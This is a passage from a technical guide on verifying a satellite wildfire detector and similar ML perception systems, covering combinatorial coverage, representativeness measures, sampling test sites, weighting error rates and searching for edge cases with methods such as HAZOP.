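Software testers faced the same rapid growth in combinations decades ago. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied real software failures and found that most involved one factor or two acting together, and none needed more than six. If failures usually depend on few factors, testers can leave most cells empty as long as every pair of classes, or every triple, appears at least once.

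This measure is called combinatorial coverage. For combinations of t classes,

coverage = (valid t-way combinations present in the data) / (all valid t-way combinations)

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) explains that a sample with k factors contains "k choose t" such combinations. An image with the wildfire table's six factors therefore contains 15 pairs. For example, an image of a large, intense fire on cloudless grassland at midday in summer covers "grassland and summer", "large and cloudless" and 13 other pairs.

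We count the pairs by multiplying the numbers of classes for every two factors and adding the results. Land type and cloud give 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, land type and season give 5 × 4 = 20, and the total across all factors is 198. Covering every pair takes at least 25 images, because each image shows only one pairing of land type and cloud.

Twenty-five images are enough. The set has one image for each pairing of a land type, numbered a = 0 to 4, with a cloud class, numbered b = 0 to 4. The remainder when a + b is divided by 5 determines the image's season, and the remainders for a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b determine its fire size, time of day and intensity, respectively. Where a factor has fewer than five classes, the spare remainders can go to any of them. Because 5 is prime, any two of the six numbers (a, b and the four remainders) identify the image, so every pair of classes from different factors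 appears at least once.

| What the data must contain | Combinations in the wildfire table | Fewest images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every class | 22 | 5 |
| Every pair of classes | 198 | 25 |
| Every triple of classes | 932 | Between 100 and 125 |
| Every cell | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The road-sign table shrinks in the same way, from 16,856 cells to 1,107 pairs, which 344 well-chosen images could cover. Real collections need more images than these minimums because collectors cannot choose which fires occur. The archive may not contain, for example, a small, intense winter fire on grassland under 60% cloud.

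Full pairwise coverage can still leave many combinations of conditions untested. The 25 images would cover every pair but fill only 1.4% of the cells, and they could contain at most 500 of the 932 triples. If the detector raises false alarms over hot roofs, for example, the failure might occur only in a city at midday in summer. A pairwise set could include every pair of these conditions without including all three together.

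It is also uncertain how well Kuhn's finding transfers to neural networks. An ordinary program often fails because two conditions send it down a branch that nobody tested. A network has no such branches, and its errors may come from a texture or a patch of glare that appears in no table. *Metric Learning* notes that applications of these ideas to deep learning have drawn criticism. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) reply to the critics in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* and report that combinatorial coverage helped them choose test sets that put models under stress. Their data came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, which are very different from satellite images of forest fires. Their approach is still practical for a verification team because suppliers of test data can use it without rights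 to the model.

A variant compares two datasets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes it as set-difference combinatorial coverage. If V is the set of t-way combinations in the verification data and D the set in the development data, the measure is

(number of combinations in V but not in D) / (number of combinations in V)

A value of zero means that every combination of conditions the verification team tested was also in the developers' data. A value of 0.4 means that 40% of the combinations are new to the model, which makes the test harder. To calculate the value, the verification team needs only the developers' list of conditions for each image, so neither side has to share its images.

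EASA has adopted the idea of pairs but words it loosely. Under another objective, LM-16, it expects an evaluation of the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". The wildfire table has 15 pairs of parameters and 198 pairs of classes. An applicant who tested one image for each pair of parameters could claim to have met the wording, though that would misread its purpose.

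### The wildfire images against the table

The team selected the wildfire verification images by land type, fire size and cloud, which account for 55 of the table's 198 pairs. The other 143 involve intensity, time of day or season. The images may have covered many of these by chance, but readers cannot check this from the published results.

The team's images could not cover even the 55 pairs. Only its large fires were in scope, and these belong to a single size class. Its three levels of cloud could together cover four of the table's five classes. The images could therefore cover at most 5 pairs of land type and size, 20 of land type and cloud, and 4 of size and cloud, or 29 of the 55. They could fill at most 20 of the 75 cells for these three factors alone.

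Those figures slightly overstate coverage. The table gives cloud as a share of a 48 by 48 pixel tile, whereas the team measured it as a share of the whole image. An image with 8% cloud may contain some tiles that are completely covered and many that are clear.

Landsat files record the date, the time and the height of the sun, so the team could easily have listed the season and hour of every image after choosing it. The gaps would have remained, but the safety case could have stated them.

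### Density and proportions

Cell and pair coverage give the same credit for one image as for a thousand. Density measures use the counts. EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes, with one dimension for each factor, and looking at how many data points each box contains. A simple summary is

(required cells with at least m samples) / (required cells)

where m is the minimum the team has decided on. With m = 1 this is ordinary cell coverage.

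For continuous factors, a team can measure coverage without boxes. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several alternatives. One draws the smallest convex boundary around all the samples, but a new sample inside the boundary doesn't increase the measured coverage, even if it fills a hole. Another draws a sphere around each sample and adds up the volumes, which can give a total above 100% if the spheres are too large. Kernel density estimation looks more promising. It places a small smooth bump on each sample and adds the bumps together, so the team can collect more samples where the total is low.

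Representativeness is a different matter. It asks whether the data occur in the same proportions as in service. Stefani and colleagues compare the two distributions, one factor at a time, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the expected share of class x in operation and Q(x) is its share in the dataset. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. The paper reports that the chi-squared test, a standard check that EASA mentions, proved unsuitable for large datasets. It suggests treating a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a failure, but stresses that these are engineering guidelines, not regulatory limits.

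Suppose that 5% of Oregon's fires occurred in winter, 15% in spring, 50% in summer and 30% in autumn, and that a team collected equal numbers from each season. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.24. Stefani and colleagues would call that moderate and recommend mitigation or targeted sampling, even though the equal split is a reasonable way to test the rarer seasons properly.

A single dataset may not work well for both estimating how often a model will fail in service and finding out where it fails. *Dataset Definition Standard* calls for conditions in their expected proportions when a team evaluates operational performance, whereas AMLAS calls for verification data that concentrates on challenging conditions, which are usually rare. A team can keep a separate set for each purpose, or it can keep one set and weight each result by how common the condition is in service, if it has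 a trustworthy estimate of that.

The divergence also works poorly when a class is missing. If the dataset has no winter fires, Q is zero and the formula gives infinity, so Stefani and colleagues replace the zero with 0.000001. In the Oregon example, with the other seasons in proportion, the result is then 0.49, just short of failure. Replacing the zero with 0.000000001 would give 0.84. Because the result depends on the replacement value, they fix one value and document it, but a reviewer learns more from a plain statement that the data contain no winter fires than from either number.

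### Cutting the table down

Most large tables contain cells that cannot occur or do not affect safety. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, offer a systematic way to remove them. The authors work at the German Aerospace Center, and their method has five steps:

1. Group related factors, for example by merging the type and the intensity of rain or snow into one "precipitation" factor.
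2. Work out which of the remaining factors depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only shows up in data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and keep any that are doubtful.
4. Divide each factor into bins, with finer bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Compare the data with the bins, list the empty combinations and create new tests to fill them.

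The team repeats the last step until every remaining combination has at least one sample. The order of the steps matters because grouping changes which factors exist, and dividing a region that a later step will delete wastes effort.

The method was tried on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It works with five numerical variables, such as the difference in altitude and the seconds left until the aircraft are closest, and uses no images. Dividing each variable into bins gave 55,296,000 combinations. Reducing two of the variables, the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed, to a single bin each left 192,000.

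Physics removed more. An aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute covers about 53 feet a second. With t seconds to go, and counting a gap of 100 feet as a near collision, the two aircraft can be in danger only if their difference in altitude is at most

100 + 53.3 × t feet

up to the domain's limit of 1,500 feet. At ten seconds the limit is 633 feet, so the method drops all larger gaps at that moment. It also drops encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations, a cut of about 60%.

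Existing simulation data, totalling 1.97 million rows, covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but it shows that even a large dataset can miss most combinations.

The 60% reduction from 192,000 combinations to 76,416 is well argued, but the much larger cut that came before it has weaker support. Stefani and colleagues gave the other aircraft's vertical speed one bin because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios, although the table of variables allows it to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute. Real aircraft climb and descend, so filling all 76,416 combinations would show complete coverage only for encounters with level traffic, and the description of the operating domain would have to include that limit.

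The method would need changes before it could help with the wildfire table. It handles factors that have a natural order or scale, and Stefani and colleagues leave purely categorical ones, such as land type, for separate treatment. They also did not use the grouping step in their case study, but it could help here. Time of day and season affect an image partly through the height of the sun, so four bands of sun height could replace their 12 combinations and reduce the table from 1,800 cells to 600. The table would then no longer account for snow and fallen leaves, which also change with the seasons. Stefani and colleagues advise temporarily splitting grouped factors to check that no new dangerous behaviour appears.

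Even a full table would not show that the model is safe, because one sample in a cell shows only that the condition was tested once. Stefani and colleagues make this point and compare the problem with an old result from software testing: running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if the line corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches the output. With a perception model, the images within a cell can also differ widely. Clear midday summer images of a small Oregon town and of Tokyo would fall in the same urban cell, but the model passing on the first would be little evidence that it would pass on the second.

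### Tagging images with their conditions

All of these measures require the team to know which conditions each image shows. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends describing each sample with attributes from the operating domain. For satellite images, much of this description is automatic. The date, time and height of the sun are in the image file, land cover and climate come from maps, and Landsat products include a layer that marks probable cloud. Fire size and intensity come from the reference labels.

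Coverage is harder to measure for ground vehicles, because maps don't show whether a track was wet or how tall the grass was when an image was taken. People can tag these conditions by hand, but slowly. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can sort very large collections by weather, surface or vegetation.

Tagging mistakes matter most in rare cells. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show standing water. A tagger that finds 90 of these and wrongly tags 2% of the others will report 288 images with standing water, but 198 of them will be dry, so the cell will look much better covered than it is. People should therefore check every image in the rare cells and a random sample from the common ones. They should also look for systematic errors. For example, a tagger that mistakes light fog for clear weather will put foggy images in the clear-weather cells, and failures caused by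 fog will then appear to be failures in good conditions.

### What EASA's research project found

EASA commissioned the two-year MLEAP project partly to find out which methods could measure completeness and representativeness in practice. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) draws on over 80 references to identify more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties. The researchers tried the most suitable methods first on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks that included avoiding collisions and inspecting aircraft for damage.

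No method the consortium tested could isolate even a subset of those influences. Most had been designed for other purposes, so their results were only indirect evidence of completeness or representativeness, and all of them needed careful expert interpretation. Some methods worked for tables of numbers and others for images, but the experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results. The consortium still dismissed few methods outright and found the methods useful for organising an assessment.

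According to EASA's guidance, images are difficult partly because nobody can codify every possible background, so checking factors such as altitude, time of day or brightness may be "too shallow". The MLEAP Consortium recommends that the team use the operating domain to decide what to collect before testing begins, then use the trained model's behaviour to find where the data need adjusting. For the wildfire detector, the second step would start with the Tokyo images. The team could divide the urban class by building density and roof temperature, then check which of the new cells produce the false alarms.

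## Choosing places and images to represent each land type and climate

The condition table lists the images a verification team needs, such as grassland in summer, but doesn't specify which grassland. Teams choose places in two ways. In purposive selection, someone picks a region that seems typical of each land type or climate, as the wildfire team did. In probability sampling, the team lists all the places of each type and picks from them at random. Purposive selection is cheaper and often good at exposing failures, but teams can't use it to estimate how often the model will fail, which they need to know to verify a requirement such as "find 95% of fires".

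### The trouble with one region per land type

The wildfire detector's safety case advises against urban use because of the false alarms over Tokyo, but Tokyo was the only city in the verification data. The false alarms may have come from something particular to Tokyo or its images, such as the city's density, roofing materials, latitude or the season, rather than from urban land in general. The data cannot separate the effects of these possible causes because they vary together, a problem statisticians call confounding.

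Suppose the error rate at a site is

e = m + a + b

where m is the average over all sites, a is the effect of the land type and b is the effect of everything peculiar to that site. With one site per type, the team learns only the sum a + b for each type, and any split of that sum fits the data equally well. Extra images of the same site make the sum more precise but don't help to divide it.

Confounding also affects passing results, where it is easier to overlook. The model did well on farmland in North Dakota, where fields are mostly large and open. Western Oregon has many orchards, vineyards and small fields bordered by trees, and the results do not show whether the model would work there. AMLAS calls for an explicit argument when data from one place stand in for another. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a team that uses records from American hospitals for a British system should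 state how local populations, policies and equipment differ, and how those differences affect the validity of the data.

Testing several sites of each type separates the effect of the type from the effect of a particular site. If the team had tested Tokyo, Santiago, Lagos and Portland, false alarms in all four would have suggested a problem with cities in general, while false alarms in Tokyo alone would have suggested a problem specific to Tokyo. If two or three cities had produced false alarms, the team could have looked for features they share. The sites need to differ in whatever the team wants to rule out, so testing four Japanese cities would have helped little more than testing one.

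Comparing neighbouring land types within one image is an easier check. A Landsat image is about 185 km wide, so one centred on Tokyo also includes farmland and forest. If the model works on the farmland but fails on the city, then latitude, season and the state of the atmosphere are unlikely to explain the failure.

The number of sites usually matters more than the number of images. Suppose that the model wrongly reports fire in 30% of urban images on average, and that this rate varies between cities with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a team picks k cities at random and takes m images of each, the variance of its estimate for cities in general is

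B/k + C/(k × m)

B is the variance between cities (0.15² = 0.0225), and C is the remaining variance between images of the same city (0.3 × 0.7 − 0.0225 = 0.1875). The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| Sample | Total images | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 city, 100 images | 100 | 15.6 |
| 1 city, 1,000 images | 1,000 | 15.1 |
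| 10 cities, 10 images each | 100 | 6.4 |
| 100 cities, 1 image each | 100 | 4.6 |

A thousand images of one city therefore carry about as much information on cities in general as nine images from nine different cities. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) cites work that measured the same effect in European land cover, where a block of 10 by 10 km gave no more information than 25 points scattered at random. Such a block contains more than 100,000 Landsat pixels.

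### Drawing sites at random

In a probability sample, the team must know each selected site's chance of being included, and every site in the region of interest must have a chance greater than zero. If the chances are unknown, the standard formulas for the error rate and its uncertainty are no longer justified, and Olofsson and colleagues find it difficult to imagine rigorous research in which using such a sample would be acceptable.

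The wildfire images fail the second condition as a sample of Oregon. The verification team took no images there, so no place in the operating domain had any chance of selection. Choosing regions because one land type dominates them also tends to leave out mixed land, such as the wooded edges of towns, where wildfires can destroy homes.

The Tokyo failures are still valid evidence, because a single confirmed failure shows that the model can fail. The passes show that it can work in new places, but they don't give a detection rate for Oregon.

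To estimate that rate, a verification team could proceed as follows:

1. Define the population, for example every image tile that the satellites would record over Oregon in daylight during one year. Each unit then has both a place and a date.
2. Divide the population into strata by land type, climate and past fire activity. Climate would separate the wet forests near the coast from the dry pine forests inland.
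3. Decide how many units to take from each stratum.
4. Draw the units with a random number generator and record each one's chance of selection, which is the number drawn from its stratum divided by the number in it.
5. Obtain an image and a reference label for every selected unit, and list the units for which this proved impossible.

In the last step, the team should resist the temptation to replace a cloudy or remote site with a convenient one nearby. Olofsson and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the sample lost to cloud or lack of access. If that share is large, the team can only judge subjectively how well the remaining sites represent the region. For the wildfire detector, discarding cloudy tiles would also remove a condition that the model has to handle.

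The team can draw sites by simple random or systematic sampling. In a systematic sample, the team picks a random starting point and then takes sites at fixed intervals. This spreads the sites evenly and usually gives a more precise estimate, but the team can only approximate the uncertainty. The usual approximation tends to overstate the uncertainty, which is the safer error for a safety case.

Strata let a team take more samples of rare but important conditions. Olofsson and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical map of forest change that covers 10 million Landsat pixels, of which 2% show deforestation and 1.5% new forest. They calculate that 641 sample pixels should be enough to estimate the map's overall accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point. If they divided the sample in proportion to area, only 13 of those pixels would come from the deforested stratum. If they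 divided it equally, 160 would, but this would leave fewer for the large strata, which have the most effect on overall accuracy. They compromise by giving each of the two rare classes 75 pixels and dividing the rest in proportion to area. A poor division makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

In their example, the map's overall accuracy is estimated at 95%, give or take 2 points, and 88% of the pixels mapped as deforestation really are deforested, give or take 7. The share of real deforestation that was mapped as such is much less certain, at 75%, give or take 21 points, because missed deforestation lies in the huge area mapped as unchanged. About 330 sample pixels represent the 6.45 million pixels mapped as unchanged open land. Each missed pixel in that part of the sample therefore adds nearly 20,000 pixels to the estimate of missed deforestation, or about a tenth of all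 the deforestation on the map.

This problem is worse for a fire detector, because active fires are much rarer than deforestation. The team could measure its false alarms with a fairly small random sample, since almost every tile is free of fire. Finding missed fires by random sampling alone would take a very large sample, so the team needs some prior knowledge of where fires are likely.

### How makers of fire and forest maps choose their sites

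Scientists who map burned land from satellites have also had to choose representative sites, and at first they too relied on convenient ones. *Development of a standard database of reference sites* (Franquesa, Vanderhoof and colleagues, 2020) mentions a NASA product tested on 11 Landsat scenes from southern Africa and a Latin American map tested on 28 scenes that space agencies donated before Landsat images were free.

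In 2014, Marc Padilla and colleagues introduced a stratified random design that allowed conclusions about accuracy worldwide for the first time. They divided the land into non-overlapping areas about the size of a Landsat scene and sorted these into seven groups of biomes, which are large regions with similar climate and vegetation, such as savannah or boreal forest. They then used an existing fire database to split each group into areas of high and low burning, and drew 105 scenes at random for 2008.

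A later dataset from the same European project covers 2003 to 2014. Its designers treated each combination of a place and a pair of image dates as a separate unit and sampled 100 units for each year. Emilio Chuvieco and colleagues used it to report how the accuracy of global maps changed over time. Franquesa and colleagues combined these and other collections into a public database of 2,661 reference files.

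| Reference dataset | How its makers chose sites | Size | Share of area burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, 2008 | Stratified random | 105 scenes | 1.35% |
| Global, 2003–2014 | Stratified random | 1,200 windows of 30 × 20 km | 3.85% |
| Africa, 2016 (Landsat) | Stratified random | 50 sites, each with a series of images | 15.72% |
| Africa, 2016 (Sentinel-2) | Systematic | 52 tiles of 110 × 110 km | 8.87% |
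| United States, 1988–2013 | Stratified random | 28 scenes in each of 6 years | 0.12% |
| Greece, 2016–2018 | Convenience | 34 files | 0.10% |

The wildfire team searched only where FIRMS had recorded a fire. The burned-area researchers used existing fire data to decide how heavily to sample each area, but they also drew some sites where the data showed little burning. Fires missing from that data could therefore appear in the sample. A test of Craft Prospect's detector could use the same approach, drawing most sites from places and weeks in which FIRMS recorded fires and fewer from the rest of Oregon.

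Even careful samples can combine random and purposive choices. The American dataset covers places selected at random within biomes, but its image dates were chosen around the peak of the fire season, so its accuracy figures describe that season best. Stratified sampling also lets a team enlarge a sample later, as this dataset shows. The global sample for 2008 had nine sites in the contiguous United States, and the researchers added 19 more to study that country in detail.

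Clouds also left gaps in these datasets. In the global set for 2003 to 2014, 24% of the area has no usable label. Franquesa and colleagues mark such areas as "no data" so that nobody mistakes them for unburned land. They also warn users to apply the estimation formulas for each sampling design, and they publish the size of every stratum for this purpose. A simple average of the results would give too much weight to areas that the designers deliberately oversampled.

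A large probability sample makes it possible to correct a map's total area for its errors, which a set of hand-picked sites does not. *GFC2020* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen et al., 2026) mapped the world's forests in 2020 at a resolution of 10 metres and assessed the map with 21,752 sample units. Overall accuracy was 91%, but 18% of the area mapped as forest was something else, and the map missed 8% of the real forest. Correcting for both errors reduces the forest area from 4,562 million hectares to about 4,070 million, which is closer to the United Nations estimate of roughly 4,170 million.

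Researchers had originally drawn the sample to check a coarser land-cover map for 2015, and experts then re-examined each unit under the definition of forest. According to Olofsson and colleagues, such reuse is legitimate as long as the analysis keeps the original selection probabilities. A verification team could likewise build one set of sites and use it for several detectors, although developers may eventually learn where the sites are.

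Even a global sample of this size has few units in any one place. If the 21,752 units were spread evenly over the world's land, only about 40 would fall in Oregon, so a global accuracy of 91% is weak evidence of the map's accuracy there. *Comparative validation of recent 10 m-resolution global land cover maps* (Xu, Tsendbazar and colleagues, 2024) compares three such maps globally, by continent and for 47 individual countries. A team that wants results for a small region generally has to make it a separate stratum and collect more samples there.

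Map-makers also try, to varying degrees, to keep the people who check a map separate from those who make it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre produced the forest map, and its *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020* reports that experts from inside and outside the centre interpreted the sample units. The separation was stricter for the Copernicus programme's new global land-cover map. *The Copernicus LCFM Service*, by Zanaga, Van De Kerchove and colleagues, reports that the Belgian institute VITO made the map and another organisation, IGNFI, checked it on a systematic global sample. IGNFI's interpreters labelled the sites without seeing the map. The map's overall accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, WorldCover.

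### Natural proportions or difficult conditions

The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* uses natural proportions and AMLAS emphasizes difficult conditions, but the two approaches overlap because the DDS also allows additional tests on situations that experts consider hard. A team still has to decide how to combine the results, and the same model can score very differently on the two kinds of data.

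*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria and its research partners, illustrates how sampling affects a score with a model that looks for scratches on painted metal parts. In production, 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. The model is right about 85% of the blue parts but only 5% of the red ones, so its expected accuracy is 69% on a simple random sample and 45% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. If the model is instead right about 20% of the blue parts and 85% of the red ones, the figures become 33% and 52%, so a balanced sample is not always the harder test. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a score without knowing the sampling strategy, and they want it described in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

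Weighting resolves much of the conflict. The team samples difficult strata as heavily as it likes, measures the error rate in each stratum, and then weights each rate by the stratum's share of operation:

p = Σ Wₕ pₕ

Here pₕ is the error rate in stratum h and Wₕ is that stratum's share. The estimated variance, in the form that Olofsson and colleagues give for overall accuracy, is

V = Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / (nₕ − 1)

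where nₕ is the number of samples from the stratum.

Suppose a detector makes errors on 2% of images in each of four land types and on 30% of images in urban areas. The plain average of the five rates is 7.6%. If only 5% of the images in operation are urban, the estimated error rate in service is the weighted average, 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, rather than the plain average.

A test set can include a larger share of urban images than would occur in operation without making the overall estimate worse. The table compares three ways of dividing 500 images among the land types, assuming the four non-urban types are equally common.

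| Division of 500 images | Urban images | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, urban rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to operation | 25 | 0.77 points | 9.4 points |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 0.71 points | 4.6 points |
| Most precise for the overall rate | 73 | 0.70 points | 5.4 points |

In this example, using more images of urban land, the difficult type, improves both the overall and the urban estimates, because results vary more between urban images and so each extra one is more informative. If all five land types had the same error rate, sampling them in their natural proportions would give the most precise overall estimate, and extra urban images would improve only the urban estimate.

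The calculation requires trustworthy weights, which differ by type of error. For missed fires, the urban weight is the share of all fires that occur in urban areas. For false alarms, it is the urban share of the fire-free tiles that the satellites photograph. Land-cover maps and past weather records can supply some of these shares, but others will be rough estimates. If urban images made up 10% of operation instead of 5%, the error rate in the example would rise from 3.4% to 4.8%. A safety case should therefore state the weights and show how much the result changes when the weights change.

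Weighting also can't correct for hand-picking within a stratum. If the team chooses the urban images that look most likely to fool the detector, the 30% error rate applies only to those images, even if they have a weight of 5%. It is better to define the difficult condition, such as dense city centres in summer, as its own stratum and draw images from it at random. The team should report hand-picked cases separately, as evidence of what can go wrong.

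Finally, a detector's average error rate can be acceptable even when its error rate in one stratum is not. If the errors in the example were missed fires, the detector would find 96.6% of all fires and meet a 95% requirement, but it would miss almost a third of the fires in cities. The wildfire detector's robustness requirement guards against this. A team needs each stratum's error rate to check that requirement, and the weighted average to compare the detector with an existing service such as FIRMS.

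### Should the test regions be far from the training data?

Nearby places tend to resemble each other, so a model may do well at a test site only because its training data included places nearby (a form of leakage). To avoid this, some researchers test only on whole regions excluded from training. Others argue that this method misestimates the model's performance.

Ploton and colleagues argued for held-out regions in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020). They trained a model to predict forest mass in central Africa from satellite and environmental data, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees. The model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in forest mass when they set aside test plots at random, but almost none when they kept test plots well away from training plots. They concluded that the usual random split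 had led map-makers to overestimate how well their models predict.

Wadoux and colleagues replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021). They ran a numerical experiment, also on forest mass, that let them compare each method's estimate with the map's actual accuracy. Testing on held-out regions made the map look worse than it was, and the ordinary random split was closer to the truth. When the available data were strongly clustered, the random split also gave poor estimates, but they were still better than those from held-out regions. The paper recommends drawing a new probability sample from the whole mapped area, which gives an unbiased estimate without any special treatment of distance.

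Much of the dispute depends on where people will use the model. If training plots are scattered throughout the mapped area, most pixels lie fairly close to one, and testing only at remote sites exaggerates how hard the area is to map. But if the plots lie in a few clusters and the map extends far beyond them, a random split tests the model only near the clusters, and Ploton and colleagues are right to distrust the result.

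The wildfire detector is closer to the second situation. Its developers trained it in South America for use in Oregon, so a random split of the South American tiles could not show how well it would transfer. The verification team reasonably chose distant regions, but the detector was not meant for use in New Zealand or Tokyo either. A random sample of Oregon would satisfy both sides of the argument, because it would be far from the training data and would represent the places where the detector is supposed to work.

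The answer would change if the developers later trained the model on images from Oregon. Some verification sites would then be near training sites, but so would many of the places the satellites photograph in service. The team should keep exact and near copies of training images out of the test, but it shouldn't exclude every site within a wide radius of a training site, because that would leave only the parts of the state least represented in training. To test a claim about worldwide use, the team would need sites from around the world, including regions where the developers had collected no data.

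### Field trials on unfamiliar ground

Teams verifying ground vehicles can rarely choose sites from an archive, because someone has to take a vehicle to each place. The US defence research agency DARPA has run a series of field trials in its RACER programme, which develops software for driving off-road at speed. DARPA supplied all the research teams with the same type of vehicle, so differences in their results came mainly from their software.

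The first experiment took place in spring 2022 in the California desert at Fort Irwin. Teams from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington made more than 40 autonomous runs of about two miles each, over six courses. DARPA then moved the trials to hillier country at Camp Roberts, also in California. In late 2023 it held a trial in Texas on 15 square miles of terrain that was new to the teams, with trees, bushes, rocks and creek crossings. The vehicles completed more than 30 runs there and covered over 150 miles with nobody on board.

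Moving to a new landscape each time makes it harder for developers to tune their software to one test site. However, the trials confound terrain with place, as the wildfire images do. All the Texas miles came from one area, so they are good evidence about that area but much weaker evidence about wooded or rocky ground elsewhere. The software also changed between experiments, so it is difficult to tell whether a better result came from easier terrain or an improved system.

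A verification team with a similar budget could learn more about terrain by driving shorter distances at more sites. It could choose at least three or four sites for each surface type, place a grid over each one and pick the routes' starting points at random, excluding only ground too dangerous to enter. It would also need to run the same software version at every site. A cautious route planner can hide a perception error by steering around it, so the team should record the perception component's output throughout and compare it with the actual ground, even on runs the vehicle completed without trouble.

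## Finding and selecting edge cases

A random sample of places and dates represents ordinary operation well, so it contains few of the situations in which a model is most likely to fail. AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) gives the example of a car driving through fog on a rainy day with its high beam on, ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. These conditions are all within the car's operating domain, but a dataset meant to represent normal driving is unlikely to include the combination.

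Suppose fog appears in 2% of a fleet's images, ice in 1%, high beam in 10% and a vehicle on the wrong side of the road in one image in 100,000. If these conditions were independent, one image in five billion would show all four, and a collection of ten million images would have a 0.2% chance of containing one. The true frequency could be higher, because fog and ice both come with cold weather, or lower, because most drivers dip their lights in fog. A dataset that covers every pair of classes in the condition table could still lack such an image. A verification team therefore has to search for edge cases deliberately, and every search method misses some.

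### Edge cases and inputs from outside the domain

An edge case lies inside the operating domain, so the model must handle it correctly, and a failure counts against the safety requirement. The team uses inputs from outside the domain to test whether the system detects that it should not rely on the model. For the wildfire detector, a grass fire visible through a gap in heavy cloud is an edge case, while any image taken at night is outside the domain.

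Unusable images and difficult but usable ones need separate scores. Otherwise, a hundred passes for reporting no fire in completely black images could hide several missed fires under cloud. Reporting no fire in a black image may also be the wrong behaviour. A model that can answer only "fire" or "no fire" cannot express doubt, and an emergency service could take "no fire" as evidence that nothing is burning. The team should check whether the software around the model withholds the result and reports that the image was unusable.

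The MLEAP Consortium notes that EASA discusses edge cases, corner cases, outliers, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs together under robustness, and that other documents define robustness differently. The consortium also groups disturbances by level, from single pixels through objects and scenes to whole scenarios. For a fire detector, these might be a dead column of pixels, an unfamiliar type of solar plant, a fire beside that plant, and a fire that smoke gradually hides over several passes. A team that tests only pixel-level disturbances, for example by adding noise, will not find out how the detector responds to the unfamiliar solar plant.

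*WildDash*, by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, is one of the few public datasets that test out-of-domain inputs. It is a benchmark of road scenes in which a model must label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. It includes 141 ordinary test cases and 15 "negative" ones, which range from an upside-down street to an aquarium, an anthill and a close-up of a white wall. Marking a negative image as invalid counts as correct. In the upside-down street, where cars are still recognisable, the usual label also counts. The models tested were noticeably less confident on altered and out-of-scope images, so a system could use low confidence as a warning.

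Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022) present the larger successor in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. It has 144 negative cases among its 776 hidden test images. They point out that ordinary scoring encourages models to guess rather than abstain, because only a guess can gain points.

### Working through a hazard checklist

Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, to work out what could go wrong in a plant. They divide the plant into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with standard guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". When they combine "more" with a pipe's pressure, for example, they consider what happens if the pressure exceeds its intended level.

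In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision. They followed information from the light source through the air to the objects in the scene, then through the lens and electronics to the algorithm, and asked where it could be lost. The seven parts of this path had 52 parameters in total, which gave 884 combinations with the 17 guide words. At least three of the authors worked through each part separately before comparing results. The exercise took a year and produced 947 distinct entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

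A verification team can use the same guide words for its own sensor. For the wildfire detector, they might lead to situations like these:

| Part of the model | Guide word | Situation to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Where else | Solar panels reflect the sun straight into the camera |
| Medium | Less (transparency) | Smoke drifts over the flames |
| Objects | In front of | A closed tree canopy covers a fire on the ground |
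| Objects | Spatial periodic | Rows of hot metal roofs resemble a fire front |
| Electronics | More (exposure) | An intense fire saturates the infrared pixels |

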